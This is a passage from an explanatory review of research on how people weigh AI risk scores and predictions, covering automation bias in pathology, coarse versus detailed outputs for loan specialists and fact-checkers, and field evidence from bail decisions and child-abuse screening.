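where w is the weight the expert gives to the AI. When the researchers fitted the two weights separately, the expert's own estimate received 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Under the countdown they were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. An expert who had first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would therefore end up near 30%. That shift could matter, because direct DNA sequencing requires about 25% tumour cells.

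Giving the AI this much weight reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results look worse at the 25% line, where an estimate becomes a yes/no answer. In 67 of 560 judgments, experts crossed the line to agree with the AI. They corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these and abandoned a right one in 38. An aid can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while its errors lead people to the wrong yes/no answer.

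Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of 7%. The denominator includes every case in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk from a wrong estimate was higher than 7%. The countdown did not make reversals more common, but the experts' average error in those reversals was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each average comes from only 19 reversals. No comparison group repeated the task without the AI, so some reversals may have occurred because experts can judge the same image differently the second time.

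Reviews of medical decision aids find similar harm. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in which clinicians gave up a correct judgment for wrong advice at rates of 6% to 11%. They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which wrong advice made incorrect clinical judgments 26% more likely. These figures are not comparable with the 65% from the flight simulation, which counts only the occasions when the aid gave a false instruction.

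### Too little weight as well as too much

People also neglect good advice. If an adviser is as accurate as the person and makes independent errors, the best weight to give the advice is about half. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice. They cite higher figures for algorithms, including 45% in one set of experiments and 54% among general practitioners estimating cancer risk. Whether these weights are too high or too low depends on who is more accurate, because moving halfway towards a much better system wastes much of its advantage and moving halfway towards a worse one does harm.

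Underuse can be even more obvious with warning signals. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants looking for road hazards ignored warning sounds, even highly reliable ones. This contradicts earlier studies in which performance improved with reliability. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) found that people who trusted an alarm system more were more willing to accept its green "let pass" signal, but no more willing to act on its alarms. Distrust may therefore lead mainly to unnecessary checks of cases the system has cleared. Loan specialists also sometimes give AI scores too little weight.

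Few of these experiments can show whether the trouble comes from giving people only a flag or score, because most compare an aid with no aid, or a reliable aid with an unreliable one. Some of the aids also gave more than that. The one in the flight simulation gave instructions, and the pathologists saw example images and highlighted cells as well as a number. The chemical plant experiments are more informative because they changed how much the alarm conveyed without changing what the system could detect. They show that a yes/no signal leaves out information people can use, but the only information they added was grades of likelihood, not reasons.

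In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a 2023 study, participants used an aid that was right 87% of the time, and some also saw an explanation of its advice. Participants followed the aid in 71% of the cases where it was wrong. Those who saw explanations rated their trust in the aid higher, at 5.49 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale, but were no more or less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

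## Do people decide better with a coarse output or a detailed one?

To test whether coarseness itself helps, an experimenter has to give everyone the same AI and vary only how much of its estimate they see. The chemical plant experiments did this with simulated faults. Two more recent experiments used real cases and reached different answers. Dreyfuss and Hoong found that loan specialists decided better with a plain yes or no than with the AI's full probability. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that fact-checkers did equally well with the full probability and with a three-level signal. The most likely reason for the difference is that the fact-checkers knew things the AI did not, while the loan specialists had no extra information.

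### How removing information can help

People who reason perfectly never decide worse with extra information, because they can ignore it. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove a version of this for AI scores: showing the full score is best if readers combine it correctly with their own evidence. A coarse signal can do better only if it counteracts a mistake readers make or saves them effort.

Suppose a loan officer should approve anyone more likely than not to repay. The AI has already used everything in the file, so its estimate is the best available. The officer nevertheless takes the average of the AI's estimate and a personal one, which for this group of applicants is 30%. The AI's estimates for them are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. (All these figures are invented.)

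1. The AI rates an applicant at 60%. The officer arrives at 45% and wrongly refuses the loan.
2. The officer approves only when the AI's estimate is above 70%, and so gets every applicant between 50% and 70% wrong.
3. The bank replaces the number with the words "above 50%" or "below 50%". Applicants above 50% average 75%, so the officer now arrives at 52.5% and approves them all.
4. Applicants below 50% average 25%. The officer arrives at 27.5% and refuses them all.

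The officer now decides exactly as the AI's estimate implies, but is no better at weighing that estimate than before. The strongest applicants raise their group's average enough that the officer accepts the marginal ones too.

The same signal can also make decisions worse. If the officer's own estimate is 20%, "above 50%" raises it only to 47.5%, and the officer refuses everyone. That includes applicants the AI rates at 95%, whom the officer would have approved after seeing the number. Moving the cut to just above 60% would solve this, since the applicants above it average a little over 80%, but the officer would still refuse those between 50% and 60%.

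Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the officer's own estimate and the officer weighs the evidence wrongly, some yes/no cutoff beats the full score. This holds whether the officer gives the AI too much weight or too little. But a designer rarely knows what each officer thinks of each applicant, so one cutoff has to serve everybody. The best single cutoff is then close to the point at which someone with only the AI's estimate would switch from refusing to approving. That point is 50% when wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad, as in Elkan's formula. This result about a single cutoff assumes that a small change in the cutoff hardly affects who follows the signal, and that the cases in which people follow it resemble the rest. It doesn't establish whether the best single cutoff beats the full score, which only an experiment can show.

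*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) describes the limits of this approach more generally, using the example of a hospital that reports a test result to a pessimistic patient. Grouping the results achieves the best possible outcome only if the groups are "safe" and "lossless". A safe group leads the patient to the right action despite the pessimism, and a lossless grouping gives up none of the information's value. In the loan example, "above 50%" is safe for an officer whose own estimate is 30% and unsafe for one whose estimate is 20%. Braghieri also proves that biased reading is hardest to correct in the decisions where information is worth most.

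### Loan specialists with a yes or a no

In autumn 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice decisions, each judged 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit, for a total of 7,450 decisions. They saw three credit scores and facts such as the size of the loan, the applicant's income and time in their current job. They earned ten cents each time they approved someone who had repaid on time or refused someone who had not.

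Every specialist worked under five conditions in random order, with ten applications in each. In one they had no AI, in another they saw the AI's probability of repayment, and in the other three they saw only whether the AI's score was above or below a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70. The instructions included the AI's accuracy and the share of applicants who repaid.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
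|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Full probability | 69.8% |
| Yes/no, cut at 30 | 68.8% |
| Yes/no, cut at 50 | 73.8% |
| Yes/no, cut at 70 | 66.6% |
| *For comparison: approving everyone* | 66% |
| *For comparison: following the AI alone* | 82% |

Specialists were four percentage points more accurate with the signal cut at 50 than with the full probability, which closed about a third of the gap to the AI's own accuracy. They also decided about three seconds faster, averaging 43 seconds. The signal mainly reduced refusals of people who would have repaid, from about 15% of decisions to 12%.

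The other two cuts did no better than having no AI. With a cut at 70, "no" includes applicants the AI rates at 60, whom the specialist should approve. The benefit came from putting the cut in the right place, so a designer who simplifies a score without working out where to cut it may gain nothing.

The four-point advantage over the full probability is also less certain than the six-point advantage over having no AI. It shrinks to about three points when the analysis adjusts for which applications each person happened to receive. Among the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, it is not significant at the usual 5% level, partly because the group is smaller.

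The details do fit the theory. When specialists' own estimate of repayment was between 34% and 66%, they got 73% of decisions right with the yes/no signal and 66% with the full probability. When their estimate was 33% or less, they got 58% or 59% right whatever they saw. In those cases, they behaved like the officer in the example whose estimate was too low for "above 50%" to make a difference.

The signal also seems to have helped mainly those who gave the AI too little weight. In a separate quiz, specialists estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after an AI inspector rejected it, and again after an equally accurate human inspector did. The 36 whose quiz answers most favoured the AI did 2.7 points better with the full probability than with the yes/no signal, although that could be chance. The other 113 did 4.4 points better with the signal.

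If people differ this much, different cuts might suit different people. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated from each specialist's past decisions that 30% would do best with the cut at 70 and 15% with the cut at 30, and predicted a further gain of 2.5 points from assigning cuts this way. The predicted gain comes from a model fitted to ten decisions per person under each condition. They registered a follow-up experiment with 200 to 300 loan staff to test the idea (*Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), but the registration lists no results.

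### Better judgment or more adherence?

The loan specialists had no residual information. The AI had access to every fact they saw, and once its estimate was known, theirs did not help predict who would repay. The best policy was therefore to approve every applicant the AI rated above 50% likely to repay and refuse everyone below. Overrides lowered accuracy on average, so a signal could raise it only by making people follow the AI more closely.

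This makes the result awkward for anyone who wants coarse outputs to preserve human judgment. The specialists were free to depart from the signal. They tended to follow it when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and to ignore it when their view was stronger. But those departures could not track the truth, which is the third condition of meaningful judgment, because the specialists had no information that the AI had not already used. A bank interested only in repayment would have done better to let the AI decide, which would have made 82% of decisions correct instead of 74%.

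Banks have other reasons to keep people in charge, including legal liability and the need to explain a refusal. Dreyfuss and Hoong present coarsening as a way to get better results while people still make the decisions, without deceiving anyone. That aim is reasonable, but the approach treats the person's own opinion as an obstacle. A bank that told its staff it had simplified the score to help them exercise their judgment would be describing nearly the opposite of what the design does.

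When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered the specialists a choice at the end of the experiment, 69 took the full probability, 45 took a yes/no signal with a cut-off they chose, and 35 took no AI. Those who wanted the signal tended to choose a cut-off above 50, perhaps because lenders train their staff more to recognise good applicants than to reject bad ones. Letting the specialists set their own cut-off would probably have reduced accuracy in this experiment, although the hospital programme that lets clinical teams pick their own alert threshold has clear advantages.

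### Fact-checkers with three levels

Agarwal and colleagues, a different team from the Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb of *Prediction Machines*, studied people who could look up facts themselves. In two stages during 2024, they asked 1,501 and then 2,000 Americans, recruited online, to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They saw an estimate from GPT-4o, then a leading AI model, of the probability that each statement was true, along with a link to a Google search. GPT-4o had no internet access, so participants could find facts it lacked by searching.

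The first stage measured a single curve, V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI puts the probability of truth at x. At x = 50%, the AI's estimate is no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. They were right more often when the AI was confident, but when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better still by copying it.

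The shape of the curve V shows whether hiding detail would help. Suppose a designer merges statements the AI rates at 24% with an equal number it rates at 81%. When the two groups are shown separately, people classify about 73% of one and 79% of the other correctly, or 76% on average. After the merger, every statement is labelled 52.5%, and at that point on the curve people are right only about 63% of the time. Accuracy falls by 13 points because the curve lies below the straight line joining the two original points. When V has this convex shape, merging cases can never raise average accuracy. Where V is straight, merging leaves average accuracy unchanged.

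Merging would help if the curve bulged upwards somewhere. That could happen if people stopped checking whenever the AI seemed confident, which economists call effort crowd-out. A vaguer signal might then keep them checking. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters did better overall with a less precise AI because they tried harder.

The fact-checkers did slacken, spending about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. But across all statements, showing them the AI's estimate reduced their average time only from 48 to 45 seconds, and their use of outside sources from 69% to 63% of statements. Their own information became only slightly worse, mainly on statements the AI rated as probably false. The data were consistent with a convex curve.

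The effort of reviewing cases can justify a coarse signal even when people don't slacken in this way. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models advice that also determines whether a person starts a review that takes effort. In this model, the best advice concentrates on the points where a review starts or stops being worth the effort, and fine distinctions elsewhere matter little. It may even group cases the person would otherwise approve at once with cases they would refuse at once, as a band labelled "uncertain, please check" would.

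In the second stage, each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. One arrangement, which the researchers call a stoplight, sorted the AI's estimates into three bands (0 to 40%, 40% to 68% and 68% to 100%) and reported only the average for the estimate's band (24%, 57% or 81%). *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) proves that when the value of information is convex and the number of possible signals is limited, the best signals divide the range into bands and report the average of each.

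| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People with the full probability | 72.3% |
| People with three levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest with the full probability | 74.9% |

The difference of 0.2 points between three levels and the full probability could easily be due to chance. Three levels lost so little because V is close to three straight lines joined together, and merging probabilities along a straight line loses nothing. The experiment therefore gives designers no reason to prefer either output for accuracy. It also suggests that much of the precision in an AI's score doesn't help the people who read it.

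Dividing the work so that people judged only the statements on which the AI was uncertain did better than leaving every decision to people, whatever form of output they saw. Hiding the AI's estimate from people when they judged those statements made almost no difference, with 74.7% correct.

### Why the experiments disagree

The fact-checkers had information the AI lacked, and the loan specialists did not. A person with an extra fact needs to know whether the AI's estimate was 51% or 99%, because the fact should overturn the first but not the second. A yes/no signal doesn't show the difference. A person with no extra facts has no use for it, and seeing it only gives them more chances to make mistakes.

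A further calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports this explanation. They asked which output would be best if the designer wanted people to agree with the AI instead of to be right. For the same participants and statements, the best output changed from the full probability to a yes/no signal with a cutoff at about 52%. So a yes/no signal is good at getting people to follow the AI, and its effect on accuracy depends on whether they should follow it in that case. In the loan experiment, following the AI was also the most accurate choice, because nobody could improve on its answer.

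Other differences could have contributed. The loan specialists were experienced professionals, while the fact-checkers were members of the public. Agarwal and colleagues tested three levels in the second stage, not two. The wording also differed. The loan specialists read messages such as "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50", which sounds like advice to approve, so some of the four-point gain in the loan experiment may have come from the word "yes". The fact-checkers saw only numbers, even with the three-level signal, because the researchers wanted to exclude any effect of wording.

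The two teams also disagree about an assumption in the fact-checking analysis, that people's accuracy depends only on the average probability they see and not on how varied the cases behind that average are. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence, as in lending. The assumption failed slightly in fact-checking. People without the AI's estimates classified 68.9% of statements correctly, against a predicted 67.3%, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are easier for people too. But the AI's estimates and people's own were only weakly correlated, and the assumption predicted accuracy with three levels to within a percentage point. It would be much less safe in a bank where staff and software use the same file.

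The two groups also misjudged the evidence, though perhaps for different reasons. The loan specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application compared with the AI's. The fact-checkers gave the AI's estimate nearly the right weight but trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiologists neglected the AI but were not overconfident. A coarser output doesn't show people how reliable their own research is, so in a case like fact-checking it may reduce errors without correcting the overconfidence behind them.

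A decisive experiment would keep the people, cases and wording the same and vary only whether participants know something the AI does not. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running experiments of this kind, using evidence the AI has not seen, such as interviews. For now, residual information is the best explanation of the conflict, but it is untested.

### When the output does not fit the decision

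Two older experiments show that the amount of detail in an AI's output matters less than the detail's relevance to the decision. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) asked clinicians to assign images of skin lesions to one of seven diagnoses. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probability for every diagnosis, but did not improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant.

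The AI is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. A clinician who learns that a lesion is probably malignant still has to decide whether it is a melanoma or another cancer, but in the loan experiment the cutoff of 50 exactly separated approval from refusal. A malignancy score might have worked better if the clinicians had only been deciding whether to refer the patient, though the experiment does not settle that.

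Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Highlighting the relevant words without giving the AI's verdict helped only slightly. Giving the verdict alone improved performance by more than 20% in relative terms, and adding that the AI was highly accurate improved it further. People do little better than chance at this task on their own, so, as in lending, the most effective output was the one that got them to follow the AI. Lai and Tan describe this as a trade-off between performance and human agency.

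A detailed score can mislead careful readers even when it is calibrated. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that in some situations a person who always trusts a "yes" more as a calibrated score rises cannot make the best decisions, because of how the score interacts with what the person already believes.

Suppose a doctor should treat any patient who is more likely than not to be ill, and has a hunch about each one. For each of two AI scores, the doctor suspects illness in half of the patients with that score. The figures are again invented.

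| AI's score | Share ill, with a hunch | Share ill, without a hunch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| 40% | 45% | 35% | 40% |

Both scores are calibrated, but a doctor who has a hunch about a patient should treat if the score is 30% and not if it is 40%. Hardly anyone would think of doing this. It can happen when the cases rated at 30% include many that only the doctor can recognise. A flag set at 35% would make things worse because, among the patients the doctor has a hunch about, it would mark exactly those who should be left untreated.

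The proposed remedy is to adjust the AI's scores so that they are also accurate at each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the AI would give different scores to patients who prompted a hunch and those who did not. The researchers later tested this in an online card game, and players benefited more from an AI whose confidence was better aligned with their own. The adjustment requires a record of what people thought before they saw the AI's score, which few organisations keep. The same record would show whether their staff have residual information.

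### What changes when the AI gets better

The fact-checking experiment used a 2024 AI model. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues added estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They ran it on 5,000 of the statements and combined its scores with the curve they had measured in 2024, without recruiting new participants.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% correct | 86.4% correct |
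| People decide with its full probability | 74.1% correct | 83.0% correct |
| Best division of work | 75.7% correct | 86.7% correct |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who saw the full probability were predicted to do slightly better than the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they do more than three points worse, because they override it too often. The best arrangement still has people judge about one statement in seven, but this raises accuracy by less than half a point. Fact-checking has become more like the loan experiment, where a yes/no signal improved results by discouraging people from using their own judgment.

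The estimates assume that people would treat a 90% from the new model as they treated a 90% from the old one. People who knew how much the model had improved might follow it more closely. The researchers also checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and blamed 12 of the disagreements on wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. If that proportion holds generally, the model's true accuracy is closer to 95%, which leaves even fewer mistakes for a person to catch.

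## Do judges and child-welfare workers keep their own judgment when given a risk score?

Unlike the loan specialists, bail judges know things about the defendant that the risk tool has not used, because they read a police officer's account of the arrest and hear from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Social workers who screen reports of child abuse are in a similar position. If this extra information is what makes human judgment worth keeping, it should improve their decisions. Researchers have studied both groups at work, using two randomised trials and several large sets of official records.

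### What the judge sees

Judges who use the PSA seldom see only its two scores and violence flag, because courts typically add a recommendation from a local matrix. The New Orleans matrix combines risks that the PSA reports separately. It converts each pair of scores into one of five risk levels and moves the defendant up a level if there is a violence flag. Each level carries a recommendation on release and supervision.

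APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to keep both detention and bail money out of these matrices. Many matrices include bail money anyway, as APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* acknowledges, although the evidence shows that financial conditions improve neither court attendance nor public safety. The version of the matrix that researchers tested in Dane County, Wisconsin, recommended cash bail for some defendants.

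### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a person's first hearing after arrest, a court official called a commissioner chose between a signature bond, which requires no money up front, and cash bail. The commissioner received a PSA printout if the case number was even and no printout if it was odd (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, so the assignment was effectively random. The printout gave the scores, the criminal history behind them, the defendant's age and the recommendation, so it contained much more information than a score alone.

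*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,262 arrests from the first year. The table shows how often the commissioner granted a signature bond at each level of the PSA's score for new criminal activity.

| PSA score | Signature bonds without the printout | Signature bonds with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 88.5% |
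| 2 | 86.2% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 45.5% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 25.0% |

When the commissioner had the printout, decisions were more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones. The two shifts almost cancelled out. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first arrest in the study, and found 705 signature bonds with the printout and 705 without it, so someone who looked only at those totals would conclude that the commissioner had ignored the tool.

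It is harder to find out whether the changes were improvements. When a commissioner demands cash, nobody learns what the person would have done after a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to compare the two groups regardless. They counted two kinds of error: a signature bond followed by a new offence, and needless bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. For each group,

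needless bail + correct signature bonds = everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond.

Because cases are assigned at random, correct signature bonds and needless bail add up to the same total, on average, with and without the printout. Researchers can't observe needless bail directly, but any rise they see in correct signature bonds means an equal fall in it.

In the figures published by Imai and colleagues, correct signature bonds made up 52.4% of cases without the printout (494 of 943) and 53.1% with it (503 of 948), so needless bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by new criminal activity fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points, but a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed a slightly updated version of the data, adjusting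 for differences between cases, and found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total.

The commissioner agreed with the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, but still went against it in more than a quarter of cases. Following it every time would probably have been worse, because the recommendations were harsher than the commissioner's own decisions and would have led to more needless bail without clearly reducing the number of signature bonds that ended in a new offence. The commissioner's decisions were better than the PSA's recommendations if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that goes wrong. At lower ratios, the data don't show which was better. Llama 3, a now very dated language model, was also harsher than the commissioner when given the PSA's inputs.

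These results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), has similar results. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the commissioner had the printout. But 28% of all defendants in the printout group were accused of a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not differ significantly either.

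Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The scores separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, and bail deterred hardly anyone. By their estimate, only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a small cash bail, so better decisions would have done little to reduce new offences. But bail's weak deterrent effect doesn't explain the unchanged error rate, which depends on how well the commissioner identified people who would offend on a signature bond, whether or not bail would have stopped them.

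One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He called the PSA the best tool he had and said he would be "astonished" to learn that it made no difference. He looked first at the score for missed hearings and paid little attention to the violence flag, because a yes/no distinction seemed too coarse. A judge who reviewed bail later in some cases also disregarded the flag, because he didn't know how the PSA calculated it.

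Hanson also believed he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If so, the two groups were more alike than the design intended, and the trial understates the tool's influence. Dane County ended the randomization four years before the final report. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

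### Kentucky's recommendation

The Dane County printout combined scores with a recommendation, so the trial can't show which of them influenced the commissioner. A change of law in Kentucky makes it possible to separate their effects. The state has used risk assessments before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. From March 2011, officials gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, then told the judge over the phone only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider this level and made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

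Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that the recommendation to set no money bail was largely a policy choice. It applied to low- and moderate-risk cases, which were about 90% of the total, but before the law judges had set no money bail in only 32% of cases. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered people with fewer than 4 points instead of fewer than 14. The legislature was asking judges to be far more lenient, although the tool's risk estimates had not changed.

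Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points has almost the same estimated risk as one with 14, but after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 points received a recommendation of leniency.

1. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it.
2. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer defendants below the line had felony convictions.
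3. The remaining 6.2 points are the effect of the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail.

Some judges may not have asked about risk levels until the law made them, so part of the 6.2 points may come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 9.9 points after the law, only 2 points more than before, which suggests judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation at 30% to 40% for defendants near the line.

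The recommendation also affected cases in which it could have given the judge little new information. People charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Albright argues that judges expected less blame for a release that followed official advice. Removing a recommendation may have had the opposite effect at ICE. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman in which releases fell by half after the agency removed the recommendation to release from its tool, although ICE changed the risk scores at the same time.

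Kentucky's experience gives some support to the idea that a coarse output leaves the decision with the judge. When judges saw only a risk level, it influenced them, but they still decided what "moderate" should mean for bail. Much of the change in their decisions came later, when the state attached an action to the level.

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. Judges gradually returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they show the recommendation's early effect but not how long it lasted.

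There is little sign that judges drifted away from the tool's recommendations because they had learned where it went wrong. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research in which Kentucky judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which doesn't look like correcting the tool's errors. It's unclear how much harm these departures did, since Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends.

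*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared people booked into jail just before and just after a large Texas county adopted a risk score. Judges released more of the later group without money bail, and fewer of them stayed in jail. Violent reoffending did not increase, though non-violent reoffending may have risen slightly. The study measures the effect around the date of adoption, which is also when Kentucky's law looked most successful.

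### How good are the overrides?

A judge who overrides a tool may have information the tool lacks, or may be making the kind of mistake the tool was built to prevent. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to distinguish the two in bail decisions. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

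When a tool is usually right, overriding it at random mostly replaces correct decisions with wrong ones, and the successful judges seem to have been more selective. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to striking events. Every bail judge has some information that the risk score leaves out, but it is hard to tell which of it is predictive, and the score doesn't help with that.

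These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the commissioner outperformed the tool, but the two studies measured different things. In Dane County, the researchers judged the tool by its recommendations, and the local matrix recommended cash bail more readily than the commissioner imposed it. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend too much bail if officials set the threshold for bail too low. Angelova's study tested whether judges who disagreed with an algorithm chose better defendants to release. Dane County's scores also predicted badly, and a single commissioner, who may have been a better decision-maker than most, handled most of the cases.

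Public pressure can make judges follow algorithms more closely without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the election, which suggests they had been responding to electoral pressure rather than to the merits of the recommendations.

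### When risk is only one consideration

Judges sometimes depart from a risk score for reasons unrelated to predicting risk. Since the early 2000s, Virginia has given judges a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies, to keep the least risky out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

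Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they regard the young as less culpable. This leniency roughly fit the division of labour that Agrawal and colleagues proposed, in which the machine predicts and a person decides what matters. A researcher who measured only how well judges predicted reoffending would count it as a mistake. Bail judges can less easily justify such leniency, because the law directs them mainly to the risks of missed hearings and new crimes.

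American Constitution Society (2018) found that Virginia's and Kentucky's reforms had little or no effect on incarceration, despite clear recommendations to reduce it. It also found that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. In Virginia, two defendants with the same score could therefore receive different sentences because their judges disagreed about how much a score should count. This inconsistency is a drawback of discretion, even when each judge has a respectable reason.

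A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, with 2,140 members of the public who made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. The assessments improved people's predictions, but also changed how they made decisions at a given level of perceived risk. In the loan task, participants became more risk-averse, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the bail task, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention.

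Suppose an official refuses any loan applicant whose risk of default seems to be above 40% (the figures are invented). The official guesses that one applicant's risk is 45%, and a risk assessment lowers that estimate to 38%, which would normally mean approval. But if reading a page about default also makes the official more anxious about it, and the cut-off drops to 35%, the applicant is still refused. The official's prediction has improved but the decision is the same, so an observer would see no influence. Other applicants, whose perceived risk is between 35% and 40%, would now be refused loans they would previously have received.

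Nobody has shown that judges react as strongly to risk scores as Green and Chen's volunteers, who had no training and weren't deciding real cases. But the usual measures would not detect such a reaction. The Dane County trial recorded the commissioner's decisions but not how risky he thought each person was, so it can't distinguish a change in his beliefs about risk from a change in his priorities.

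### Screening reports of child abuse

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a score from 1 to 20, based on county records. The score mainly reflects the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

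A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate the inputs for some reports and display the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown. Staff had changed their decisions in response to the tool after its launch, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

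This is some of the best field evidence that people can override a machine selectively, when it is wrong. The staff heard the caller's allegations and could look up a family's history themselves, so a score based on faulty records would often have conflicted with what they knew. An error in how the tool weighs correct records would be much harder to notice, and Loomis had the same difficulty with COMPAS.

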